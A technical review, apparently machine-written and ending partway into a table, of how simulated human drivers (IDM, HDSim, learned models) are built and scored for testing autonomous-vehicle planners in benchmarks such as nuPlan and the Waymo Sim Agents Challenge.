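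The calculation oversimplifies distraction in at least two ways. First, drivers can notice something while looking elsewhere. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) allows for this by combining a modified IDM for ordinary following with a separate model of braking before a crash. In the braking model, a driver who glances off the road still partly perceives the car ahead growing larger. Second, lapses probably do not occur at random. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) considers a constant rate of distraction along the road, but points out that crashes cluster at particular places and in particular traffic conditions.

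Wang and colleagues describe several more elaborate "cognitive" models, which simulate where the driver is looking. In one, Re:sim, drivers perceive only what is within their line of sight and field of view, judge which objects are hazardous, and then use an ordinary car-following rule. Another, the stochastic cognitive model, simulates where drivers look and for how long, so it could produce a driver who misses the tested vehicle's indicator because they are checking a mirror. Wang and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that such models are valid in critical situations.

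### HDSim: distorting what a learned driver sees

The same method works for driver models that are not formulas. *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes HDSim, a system built around Roach, a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. Roach drives using an overhead picture of the scene, and HDSim alters that picture without changing the policy.

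A large language model first writes a description of the driver's personality, physical state and attention. It then turns the description into short programs that alter the picture by changing the size or position of objects or the colour of traffic lights. Cars ahead might appear further away than they are to an aggressive driver, and straight lane markings might appear curved to a drunk one. Personality stays fixed during a drive, physical state changes periodically, and lapses of attention occur at random.

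Li and colleagues tested six planners in Town05, one of CARLA's simulated towns, with 30 background vehicles. Each test covered 10 routes, run three times. They measured CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The InterFuser planner scored 100 among normal Roach drivers.

| Background drivers | Fall in InterFuser's score |
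| --- | --- |
| All cautious | 21.9% |
| All distracted | 35.4% |
| All fatigued | 38.1% |
| All drunk | 52.3% |
| All aggressive | 54.5% |
| All cautious and distracted | 48.3% |
| All fatigued and distracted | 60.0% |
| All aggressive and drunk | 64.7% |
| Ten each of the last three kinds | 36.9% |

Mixed traffic was easier for InterFuser than uniformly aggressive traffic, and easier than traffic made up entirely of any one of the three driving styles in the mix. Li and colleagues suggest that the different styles offset one another. Four of the other five planners also lost less in mixed traffic than in uniformly aggressive traffic, though one of the four, LMDrive, had almost equal losses of 21.7% and 21.9%.

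Small differences between the styles may be due to chance. The scores come from 30 drives per condition, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error. Some combinations are also hard to explain. Making drunk drivers distracted as well reduced the fall from 52.3% to 31.3%, and making them cautious reduced it to 14.7%, a smaller fall than for sober cautious drivers. These results could reflect real interactions or quirks of how HDSim combines its distortions.

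Li and colleagues say that HDSim reveals up to 68% more failures. The figure appears to come from a planner called AIM, whose driving score fell by 67.6% among aggressive drivers. But the score does not measure the number of failures, because one serious collision can lower it more than several minor offences. Li and colleagues also conclude that three planners with low scores performed more consistently across driving styles. However, VAD, for example, scored only 13.9 in normal traffic, so its score could not fall far.

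To check how realistic the simulated drivers were, Li and colleagues had five people with two to three years' driving experience label 3,901 recorded trajectories as aggressive, cautious, fatigued or distracted. They trained classifiers on these labels, then ran the classifiers on 900 simulated trajectories of each style. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a style's trajectories that a classifier correctly identifies with the share of its identifications of that style that are correct.

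| Style | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Cautious | 98.1% |
| Aggressive | 97.8% |
| Fatigued | 72.7% |
| Distracted | 45.0% |

Classifiers could easily recognise HDSim's aggressive and cautious drivers, but not its distracted ones. Nobody checked the drunk drivers, even though they appear in the hardest test. The labels are also a weak standard, because somebody watching a car's path can see that it is fast or close to another car, but can only guess whether the driver is tired. The check therefore measures agreement with five people's idea of each style more than with drivers known to be in that state.

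Li and colleagues also matched three simulated collisions to real crashes in American government records. The matches support the idea that such crashes can happen, but three chosen cases can't show how often they do.

HDSim's results show that distorting a capable driver's perception can greatly reduce the scores of planners that do well among drivers with undistorted perception. They do not show how HDSim's traffic compares with IDM traffic as a test, because its normal drivers were learned too.

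### Risky and inconsistent choices

HDSim treats aggression as an error. Its aggressive drivers follow closely because the car in front looks further away to them than it is. A real driver may judge the distance correctly and accept the risk. A test builder can find out which kind of aggression a simulation contains by rerunning an episode with accurate, immediate perception. If the driver still tailgates or blocks a merge, the behaviour is a choice rather than the result of misperception.

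*Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* separates the two by giving each IDM driver a sensitivity to risk, δ, between 0 and 1. The driver uses the lowest of three accelerations, one for an empty road, one for following, and this one:

a [1 − (vT/s)^γ / (1 − δ)]

The ratio vT/s is the driver's desired gap divided by the actual gap, and it represents how demanding the driving is. The exponent γ sets how sharply the driver responds. With γ = 1 and T = 1.2 s, a driver at a steady 20 m/s settles 30 m behind the car ahead if δ is 0.2, and 120 m behind if δ is 0.8. The paper uses these two values of δ to illustrate a risk-taker and a risk-averse driver, but few people would leave a six-second gap in ordinary traffic.

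In the paper's example, both drivers receive a phone call. The risk-averse driver slows down and leaves more room, while the risk-taker keeps driving the same way. Distraction could therefore make merging easier for the tested vehicle near the risk-averse driver and more dangerous near the risk-taker. The formula has no term for the call, so a test builder would have to change T or δ when the call begins.

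Other models describe how people depart from consistent, well-informed choice. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and give too much weight to small probabilities. The drivers in the earlier study who stopped at a light that rarely turned red fit this pattern. According to the same paper on risk sensitivity, Hamdar and colleagues built prospect theory into a model of car-following in congestion. In a merge, the reference point could matter most. A driver who regards the space ahead as already theirs may see letting a car in as a loss, while another driver with the same view of the road may not mind.

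People may also think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions level-k models, which represent this as different depths of reasoning. In a merge, a level-0 driver might hold their speed. A level-1 driver expects the other car to hold its speed, so they give way. A level-2 driver expects the other car to give way, so they close the gap. If the planner also predicts that the other driver will yield, neither yields, even though both perceive the situation accurately.

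These additions do not make a driver inconsistent from one encounter to the next. Fang and colleagues estimate how much weight each human driver gives to their own progress and to the effect on others, then revise the estimate as they watch the driver. A test builder could instead set these weights and change them between encounters. The same driver might then let the tested vehicle in once and block it the next time, which would cause problems for a planner that assumed the driver was always polite.

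### When an error makes the test unfair

Any planner will have collisions if the other drivers make bad enough mistakes. It can do very little, for example, if a distracted driver runs into the tested vehicle while it waits at a red light. In the cut-in, however, the planner chooses which gap to accept. With the glances described above, the longest possible delay is 3.5 s, and a driver with that delay who brakes at 4 m/s² needs 20.6 m to avoid a collision. A planner that accepts a gap of 15 m has a collision about once in 27 merges, and waiting for a gap of 21 m would avoid all of these collisions. Including drivers' lapses in the test therefore shows a real difference between the planners, even though every crash involves a distracted human.

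HDSim's scores do not separate these two kinds of collision. In one of its examples, a fatigued driver runs into the tested vehicle after it brakes abruptly. Whether that is the planner's failure depends on why the vehicle braked. Li and colleagues argue that their simulated drivers are competent enough not to distort the results. But when they scored those drivers on the same routes in normal traffic, the drunk and aggressive ones scored about 12 points below the normal driver's 91.2. Some of the collisions in the main experiment may therefore have been entirely the background drivers' fault.

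One way to judge a planner's error is to compare it with what a careful, competent driver could have done. Wang and colleagues describe a model of such a driver, developed in Japan and included in a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. When another car cuts in and the time to collision is below 2 s, the modelled driver starts braking after 0.75 s and builds up to about three-quarters of g. If the model, placed in the tested vehicle, avoids a collision that the planner does not, the planner probably should have avoided it too. Because the model only brakes, it can be used to judge the planner's response to another car's cut-in, but not the planner's own decision to change lanes.

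The frequency of errors matters too. If every driver in a test has a 2.5 s delay and brakes at 4 m/s², the 15 m cut-in always ends in a collision. If one driver in 50 is that slow, the cut-in ends in a collision 2% of the time. Both tests expose the same weakness, but the second can also estimate how often it would cause a crash, provided the one-in-50 figure is right. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* points out that driver errors are more common than crashes and many end harmlessly. A test that keeps only the errors that lead to a crash would therefore overstate the risk.

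Rare errors take a long time to appear by chance, so testers can make them more frequent and give each one less weight. An error made 20 times as common, for example, counts one-twentieth as much. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses a method that makes dangerous events more frequent, which speeds up testing by orders of magnitude. Its safety estimates remain unbiased, but only with respect to the simulated traffic. The paper lacked real-world data for a direct comparison of that traffic's density, speeds and waiting times. If the simulated drivers look away twice as often as real ones, the reweighted result will still contain that mistake.

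## Checking how closely simulated drivers resemble people

Researchers check simulated drivers mainly by comparing them with recordings of real traffic. Some also ask people to judge a simulated driver, or to drive near an automated vehicle in a simulator. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) appears fairly close to human driving on some measures and far from it on others, partly because the measures detect different faults.

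### Distance from the recording

The simplest measure is displacement error, the distance between the simulated car and the recorded car at the same moment, averaged over the run. As in calibration, small errors in speed add up. A simulated driver who is always 1 m/s too slow has an average error of 4 m over eight seconds, even if their driving is otherwise natural.

Displacement error can also favour a simulated driver who always makes the most common choice. Suppose 70% of people in some situation give way and 30% go first, and the two choices put the car 10 m apart. A simulated driver who gives way 70% of the time has an expected error of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.2 m. One who always gives way has an expected error of only 3 m, but tests with that driver don't show how a planner handles the 30% of people who go first.

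Because a person could plausibly have driven differently in the same situation, researchers often simulate several futures and score only the one closest to the recording. A model can therefore score well if one of its futures matches what the person did, however strange the others are.

### The Waymo realism score

The most widely used alternative comes from Waymo's competition to build realistic simulated drivers. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full range of human behaviour instead of one recorded path. The 2023 winner, MVTE, had a larger average displacement error from the recorded paths (3.9 m) than a lower-ranked entry, MTR+++ (2.1 m).

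A model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. It controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, including the autonomous vehicle that made the recording. The scoring program then calculates nine quantities:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs.
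- **Road position:** distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road.

For each quantity, the program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and finds the share p that falls in the same bin as the recorded value. If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds are in the same bin as its recorded speed at some moment, p is 0.25. The program combines the T recorded moments into a likelihood m for each quantity, then takes a weighted average of the nine likelihoods:

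m = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p]

score = Σ w m

The first formula is a geometric mean, so implausible moments lower m more than they would lower an ordinary average. If p is 0.4 half the time and 0.1 the other half, m is 0.2, while the ordinary average is 0.25.

The histogram pools all eight seconds, so a simulated driver can brake a little earlier or later than the recorded one without scoring lower. As a result, even an exact copy of the recording scores less than 1. If a car spends half the time at 10 m/s and half at 15 m/s, a copy of its motion fills two bins equally and scores 0.5 for speed. Copying every recording scored 0.722 in 2023, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. With the 2024 version of the score, Distelzweig and colleagues got 0.80 for recorded driving and 0.41 for random movement.

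Even a perfect model of human drivers would probably score below this ceiling, because it could predict that 30% of people go first, but not whether the person in a particular recording did.

### What the realism score overlooks

Pooling accelerations across the eight seconds hides their timing, which is often what matters in a merge. A driver who brakes before the tested vehicle pulls in can have the same acceleration histogram as one who brakes afterwards.

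Collisions and leaving the road each account for 25% of the total score, while all four motion quantities together account for 20%, according to Cornelisse in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Exact copies of recorded driving scored 0.82 on a cleaned set of scenes, but only 0.57 after Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 runs. Adding a collision at every moment of a single run hardly changed the score, because the collision part of the score depends only on whether a run contains a collision.

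The score is therefore a poor check on the error-prone drivers described in the previous section. If a driver crashes in one of the 32 runs, the collision likelihood falls from 1 to about 31/32, which lowers the total score by only 0.008. But one crash in 32 eight-second runs is one every 256 seconds, far more often than real drivers crash.

Errors in the recordings also distort the score. In 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories, almost certainly because of labelling errors, and departures from the road in 16.3%. A copy of the recordings that was exact except that it never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

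A driver model can also score higher while driving worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. Self-play scored 0.68 alone and 0.725 with some human data added. A version of SMART, the learned driver model, scored 0.755 despite colliding more often and completing fewer of its tasks.

The score does not distinguish well between driving styles either. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single policy that can drive aggressively or cautiously. Both styles scored 0.68 in the study's most interactive scenes, although the average displacement error was 5.4 m for the aggressive driver and 14.1 m for the cautious one.

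Perhaps most importantly for planner tests, the challenge does not put an unfamiliar planner among the simulated drivers, though Montali and colleagues suggest doing so in future. A good score therefore shows that a model can continue recorded scenes plausibly, but it is weaker evidence of how the model responds when the tested vehicle does something unexpected. The earlier comparison of CATK and SMART shows that a model can match recordings better yet react slightly worse.

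### How the IDM scores on realism

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the IDM and SMART on 1,000 interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings.

| | Random movement | IDM | SMART | Recorded driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall realism | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Motion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Interaction | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Road position | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

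On a scale where random movement scores 0% and recorded driving scores 100%, the IDM scores about 67% and SMART about 85%. The overall scores were the same on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, although one might expect a rule that only follows the car ahead to do worse in complicated traffic.

The IDM's largest shortfall is in motion, but motion has so little weight that matching SMART there would raise the IDM's overall score by only about 0.02. The IDM also produced the same future in all 32 runs, which lowers its score. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied runs of one learned model scored 11% better than 32 identical ones. Redrawing the drivers' IDM parameters for each run might therefore raise the score, even though every driver would still ignore the next lane.

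Hagedorn and colleagues list a wider gap, also on Waymo's recordings, with 0.62 for the IDM and 0.76 for SMART. The two models score the same on motion, at 0.48, and the IDM trails most on road position, at 0.56 against 0.86. Distelzweig and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern. Hagedorn and colleagues compiled their figures from other publications, including an entry to a different Waymo challenge about generating scenarios, so the conditions may not have matched. The IDM formula sets only acceleration, so the code that steers the cars probably affects the scores too.

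The realism score of 0.76 also belongs to a different version of SMART from the one used to test the planners. The version in the planner tests was trained on nuPlan recordings and produces a single future, whereas the challenge requires 32 different ones. The planner tests also last 15 seconds, nearly twice as long as the runs used for the realism score.

Other rules can produce a similar score. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO's rule-based traffic on the 2024 version.

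Newer scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because Waymo added a measure of running red lights in 2025, according to its *Sim Agents*. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, an unofficial list, shows scores from 0.770 to 0.786, with a model called SMART-R1 in first place. Cornelisse (2025), in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, says it is hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries, according to Waymo's *Challenges*.

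### Time to collision and variety

Researchers can also compare one quantity across all the traffic. For time to collision, they make one histogram from the recordings, P, and another from the simulation, Q. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each histogram with their average, M:

divergence = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is zero if the histograms are identical. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used this measure on eight-second runs of difficult nuPlan scenes. The divergence was 0.0615 for IDM traffic and 0.0149 for their own learned drivers. Their system applies the learned model only to the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested vehicle and replays the rest from the recording, which could make the traffic look more realistic. But the divergence was also low, at 0.0180, for Nexus, the model they built on, presumably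 without replaying any vehicles.

The divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but it doesn't identify which errors a driver model makes. A learned model that did not react to other vehicles had a divergence of 6.20 × 10⁻², almost the same as the IDM's. But its off-road rate was 10.2%, compared with 0% for the IDM, and its rate of collisions with the tested vehicle was 8.9%, compared with 2.3%.

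Dangerous moments can also be too rare to affect the divergence much. Suppose the time to collision is below a danger threshold in 2% of recorded moments but only 1% of simulated ones. If the traffic is otherwise identical, the divergence is only about 0.001, although the simulation has half as many dangerous moments as it should.

In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues made similar comparisons at German motorway entries and exits. For acceleration, the divergence from the recordings was 17.6 × 10⁻² for the IDM with MOBIL and 0.9 × 10⁻² for one of their best learned models. For the number of lane changes, the rule-based drivers were slightly closer to the recordings, at 0.23 × 10⁻² against 0.32 × 10⁻². Matching the number of lane changes does not mean that simulated drivers change lanes at the right moments or leave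 enough room.

Peng and colleagues measured variety by comparing the end points, lengths and curvature of the cars' paths. On their scale, recorded traffic scored 0.988, their learned drivers 0.987, the non-reactive model 0.979 and the IDM 0.841. The measure counts differences between paths whatever their cause, so it also picks up differences that arise because identical drivers are on different roads or because drivers swerve off the road. To find out whether drivers differ in how they treat a merging car, a test builder needs to compare their responses to the same merge.

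### Why the IDM's gap looks small or large

The figures below come from different recordings, so they can be compared only within a row. Lower is better for displacement and divergence, and higher is better for realism. Variety should be as close as possible to the recorded value of 0.988.

| Measure | Study | Recordings | IDM | Learned driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism | Hagedorn and colleagues | Waymo | 0.62 | 0.76 (SMART) |
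| Realism | Distelzweig and colleagues | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.67 | 0.74 (SMART) |
| Average displacement | Hagedorn and colleagues | nuPlan | 9.60 m | 0.75 m (SMART) |
| Average displacement | Distelzweig and colleagues | Waymo, interactive scenes | 7.36 m | 3.74 m (SMART) |
| Time-to-collision divergence | Peng and colleagues | nuPlan, difficult scenes | 6.15 × 10⁻² | 1.49 × 10⁻² (their own) |
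| Variety of paths | Peng and colleagues | nuPlan, difficult scenes | 0.841 | 0.987 (their own) |

Realism scores tend to differ little between driver models, because half of the score depends on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The recorded driver usually did both, and rule-based drivers are good at this too. Displacement error, by contrast, has no upper limit and grows for as long as a driver travels at the wrong speed. On an open road, an IDM driver whose desired speed is 2 m/s too low could have an average error of about 8 m over eight seconds. Correcting the desired speed might remove most of that error without making the driver better at merging.

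Hagedorn and colleagues took the 9.60 m figure from an earlier paper on motion prediction and planning, so it may describe the IDM used as a planner for a single car. SMART's error also varies fivefold between the two studies, which used different recordings and different sizes of the model. The 9.60 m and 0.75 m figures therefore don't show that SMART is 13 times as realistic as the IDM.

### Tests with people

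Another approach is to ask people whether a simulated driver seems human. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, showed 92 people 16 videos of a car cutting in. In each video, a person, a rule-based program or one of two more elaborate programs controlled the car. One of those two chose actions that minimised a penalty, and the other used game theory.

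| Driver of the car cutting in | Viewers who thought it was human |
| --- | --- |
| Person | 69% |
| Cost-minimising program | 74% |
| Game-theory program | 63% |
| Rule-based program | 35% |

Viewers could not reliably distinguish the two elaborate programs from the person. The rule-based program, which was not the IDM, kept a constant speed and cut in only when it calculated that there was enough time.

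Woo and Ahn also linked two driving simulators so that participants could drive the car behind. This time, 75% thought the human driver was human, and 12.5% thought the rule-based driver was. The sample was small, and the percentages are consistent with only eight answers for each type of driver. Participants said that abrupt steering at the start and slowing down while crossing the lane line seemed less human. Their answers concern how a car cuts in, so they are little evidence of whether an IDM driver reacts like a person when another car cuts in.

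A driving simulator can test that reaction directly. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, recruited 36 drivers, 18 aggressive and 18 defensive, for a motorway merge. An automated car signalled to move in, and each participant decided whether to make room. Among defensive drivers who trusted the automated car, the median smallest time gap was 2.44 s. Among defensive drivers with low trust, the smallest time gap fell as low as 0.84 s.

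This suggests that a single "defensive" setting may not represent how cautious people respond to an automated car. But participants rated their trust after the merge, so a close encounter could have caused the low trust instead of resulting from it.

Connecting several human drivers shows how their reactions affect one another. In Dong and colleagues' testbed, four people and four automated cars drove in a line at about 10 km/h. When the leading car slowed briefly, the human drivers amplified the change in speed and the automated cars damped it. In a second experiment, the leading car slowed almost to a stop, and three collisions followed, even though the drivers had been told to be cautious.

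These collisions are weak evidence about real roads. The leading car braked at only 0.28 m/s² and took about nine seconds to slow down, which should give an attentive driver in a real car plenty of time to react. Some participants may have found it hard to judge distances on a screen. Testbeds like this can include human reactions that the IDM lacks, but they can also add errors that people would not make in a car.

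### Predicting performance on the road

In principle, tests with more realistic simulated drivers should better predict how a planner will perform on the road. Hagedorn and colleagues argue that SMART narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but their evidence is that it resembles recorded traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues, Distelzweig and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all ran their planners only in simulation, so their results cannot show whether a score among learned drivers predicts road performance better than a score among IDM drivers.

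Dong and colleagues offer a limited comparison with real driving. The automated cars in their testbed damped changes in speed, as cars with the same type of controller had done in an earlier road test. This similarity supports using the testbed to study that effect, but does not show that the testbed can predict how often a planner will merge safely.

Realism also depends on the purpose of the simulation. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, found that realism measures did not identify the best simulated drivers to train against. Cornelisse recommends measuring how drivers accept gaps, yield and negotiate, and treating safety separately. Rare, dangerous conflicts are still hard to model, partly because people respond to them in different ways.

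To check directly how well simulated drivers stand in for people, researchers could test several planners on the road, in simulation with IDM drivers, and in simulation with learned drivers, then compare the results. They would need more than a few planners, since a random ranking of three has a one-in-six chance of matching their order on the road. They would also need to measure outcomes more common than crashes, such as failed merges or hard braking by the driver behind.

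Researchers can do a smaller check with recordings of real cut-ins. As in calibration, they replace the driver behind with a simulated one, but here they compare when and how hard the two drivers brake. This tests the reaction that a planner relies on when it merges, but only for the kinds of cut-in in the recordings.

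## Reading a score earned against rule-based drivers

The planner PDM-Closed gets a closed-loop score of 92 out of 100 in nuPlan when it drives among IDM drivers. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced the planner and tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 15-second scenarios that many later papers also use. What the 92 means depends on how nuPlan calculates the score and how easy the drivers and scenarios made the planner's task.

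### How nuPlan calculates the score

Karnchanachari and colleagues calculate the score from four multipliers, which lower it for serious failures, and the average of four qualities. The thresholds below come from Dauner and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023).

| Measure | Role | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
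| No at-fault collision | Multiplier | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; 0.5 for an object such as a traffic cone |
| Staying on the drivable area | Multiplier | 0 for leaving it |
| Driving in the right direction | Multiplier | 0.5 for more than 2 m in oncoming traffic; 0 for more than 6 m |
| Making progress | Multiplier | 0 for covering less than 20% of the human driver's distance |
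| Time to collision | Weight 5 | All or nothing; must stay above 0.95 s |
| Progress along the route | Weight 5 | Share of the human driver's distance, up to 100% |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls with the size and duration of the excess |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | All or nothing; limits on acceleration, jerk and similar quantities |

The score for a scenario is

100 × (product of the multipliers) × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

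A planner that covers 80% of the human's distance in a scenario and does everything else perfectly scores 94. It loses 12.5 points for one uncomfortable moment, 31 for a close approach, and all 100 for an at-fault collision with another car. The final score is the average over all scenarios, so one extra collision per hundred scenarios lowers it by about a point, as does covering 3% less distance in every scenario. Two planners with scores of 91 and 92 may therefore differ in safety or only in speed, and readers need the sub-scores to tell which.

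When Distelzweig and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on Val14, it lost 7.9 points. The largest loss was 3.0 points for making 90% of the human's progress. It also lost 2.1 points for at-fault collisions and 1.9 for close approaches. Across all types of shortfall, the losses add up to slightly more than 7.9 because several can occur in the same scenario. Some of the lost progress isn't a fault. Dauner and colleagues point out that the human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it can hardly match their distance.

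### Who gets the blame for a collision

NuPlan counts a collision against the tested vehicle if the vehicle hits something stationary, if its front hits something moving, or if something touches its side while it is at an intersection or in more than one lane. It doesn't count any other collisions, including most of those in which the tested vehicle is hit from behind.

In the earlier example, the tested vehicle pulls in 15 m ahead of a car travelling 5 m/s faster. nuPlan can score this same decision differently depending on how the driver behind reacts. An IDM driver brakes hard and avoids contact, and the planner can still get full marks, because the time-to-collision measure ignores vehicles behind and none of the eight measures covers the braking that a planner forces on others. If a slower-reacting driver hits the tested vehicle from behind once it is fully in the lane, nuPlan does not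 count the collision as the planner's fault. But if that driver hits the tested vehicle's side a moment earlier, while it straddles the line, the planner scores zero.

Distelzweig and colleagues changed the rule for their own benchmark, so that it counts against the planner when a car hits the tested vehicle from behind during a lane change. Collision figures from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

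Clumsy simulated drivers can also lower a planner's score. In a junction example from Peng and colleagues, an IDM car coming from the right always forces its way through because it does not react to the tested vehicle. If such a car hit the tested vehicle's side, nuPlan would count the collision as the planner's fault. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the recorded human drive a no-collision sub-score of 98.8 among replayed cars and 85.6 among IDM cars. The human's path was the same in both tests, but among IDM cars nuPlan counted it at fault for a collision in roughly one scenario in seven.

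IDM cars can also block the road, as Jaeger and colleagues note, and the planner then makes less progress than a human who was not blocked. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports a related bias, in which measures tied to the human recording penalise planners that drive differently from the human, however well they drive. This bias appears even with ordinary IDM drivers.

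Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, checked how often low scores were the planner's fault. They found 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 and traced the cause of each:

| Cause | Scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Tested vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| Object suddenly appeared in its path | 7 |
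| IDM driver did something unsafe, such as running a red light | 8 |
| Collision with a pedestrian on a recorded track | 6 |
| Collision with an IDM driver that ignored a merging lane | 4 |
| Basic planner failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |

Only the last 13 are clearly the planner's own failures. At least 28 of the 51 came from the simulation or its drivers.

### What the test is good for

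A planner that fails among attentive drivers who stay in their lanes probably has a fault, if someone has reviewed the episode and ruled out the causes above. Getting stuck at a stop line, for instance, would be a fault in any traffic. Each episode is repeatable, so a developer can also find out why the planner failed. Hallgarten and colleagues traced two of PDM-Closed's collisions with jaywalkers to a time horizon that was too short.

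The test is also useful for comparing versions of the same planner. Dauner and colleagues removed parts of PDM-Closed one at a time and reran the same scenarios. Removing the planner's forecast of other road users lowered its score in this traffic from 92 to 86.

Small differences between planners deserve more caution. Among IDM drivers, PDM-Closed has a no-collision sub-score of 97.9, and CaRL, a learned planner, has 97.1. The difference is about nine scenarios out of 1,118, and another selection of scenarios could easily reverse it.

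The test can't measure a crash rate for real roads. Val14 contains only 4.7 hours of driving, and its scenarios were selected by type, with up to 100 from each of 14 types, so they don't represent ordinary driving. PDM-Closed had about one collision every 12 minutes, and many of them were not its fault. Even a planner with no collisions in 4.7 hours could, at the 95% confidence level, have a true rate as high as one every hour and a half. The simulator also gives planners the exact positions of everything around them, so the test leaves out crashes that begin when a sensor misses something.

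Nor can the score establish that a planner can negotiate. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, yet it scores 92.

### What planners gain from IDM drivers

An IDM driver yields as soon as the tested vehicle becomes the car in front. A planner that merges into small gaps can therefore avoid collisions without predicting whether the other driver will let it in. The IDM driver yields this way only to a vehicle in its own lane, so it may not yield at all at a junction or beside a merging lane.

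IDM drivers often leave plenty of room as well. With the typical settings from the earlier examples, the gap they leave is about twice the most common one in dense traffic on German motorways. A planner that needs 30 m to merge could do so among these IDM drivers but might wait a long time on a real motorway.

In nuPlan, rule-based drivers keep to the lane centre, rarely cut in and usually change speed smoothly, so even a crude forecast of their positions a few seconds ahead is often right. Dauner and colleagues call this traffic "unrealistically passive", although their own planner did very well in it.

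### PDM-Closed, step by step

Motional, the company behind nuPlan, ran a public planning competition in 2023. The round with IDM drivers was the last and most complex of three, according to Motional's *2023 nuplan challenge*. Dauner and colleagues' team finished first of 25 with a version of PDM-Closed that added a learned component. This component adjusted only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller does not use, so it raised the open-loop score without changing the driving.

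PDM-Closed works as follows:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line as its path.
2. It forecasts where other road users will be over the next 8 seconds by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 candidate trajectories, from five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centre line, or 1 m to either side). The IDM formula sets the acceleration in each.
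4. It simulates each candidate for 4 seconds with the same controller and vehicle model as nuPlan.
5. It scores the results with a close copy of nuPlan's own score, leaving out the speed limit and the minimum-progress rule.
6. It drives the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within 2 seconds.

The evidence suggests that PDM-Closed gains little from using the same formula as the traffic. It uses the IDM to plan its own speed but not to predict other drivers, so its plans don't rely on them braking. A plain IDM planner uses the traffic's formula just as fully but scores only 77. Neither planner depends on IDM traffic. Among replayed cars, which never yield, the plain IDM planner scores 76 and PDM-Closed scores 93.

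PDM-Closed probably gains more from how closely it matches the scoring system. It tests its options against nearly the same rules that nuPlan uses to score it, and it allows for the controller's errors in advance. Dauner and colleagues say this is why it can match or beat the recorded human drive, which nuPlan's controller sometimes fails to follow accurately.

### Fifteen candidates against learned planners

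Distelzweig and colleagues report that a simple planner with 15 IDM candidates and collision checks, essentially the PDM-Closed method, still outscores several learned planners, including CaRL, PlanTF and DTPP, on Val14. They conclude that the benchmark barely measures interaction with other drivers.

In Hallgarten and colleagues' results, PDM-Closed leads DTPP by 19 points but CaRL by only 1.5. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL very differently, using reinforcement learning, in which the planner improves by trial and error. Its reward was the share of the route it completed, reduced for offences such as speeding, and a collision ended the episode. NuPlan always simulates 15 seconds, so they added a small bonus for each moment without a serious failure, to discourage CaRL from crashing after it finished the route. CaRL trained on 500 million samples. IDM drivers controlled the other cars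 in about half of the training episodes, and the rest used log replay.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained a second version on twice as many samples, with a reward that used the same 5:5:4:2 weights as nuPlan's score. The table shows their Val14 results.

| Planner | How it works | Score among replayed cars | Score among IDM drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
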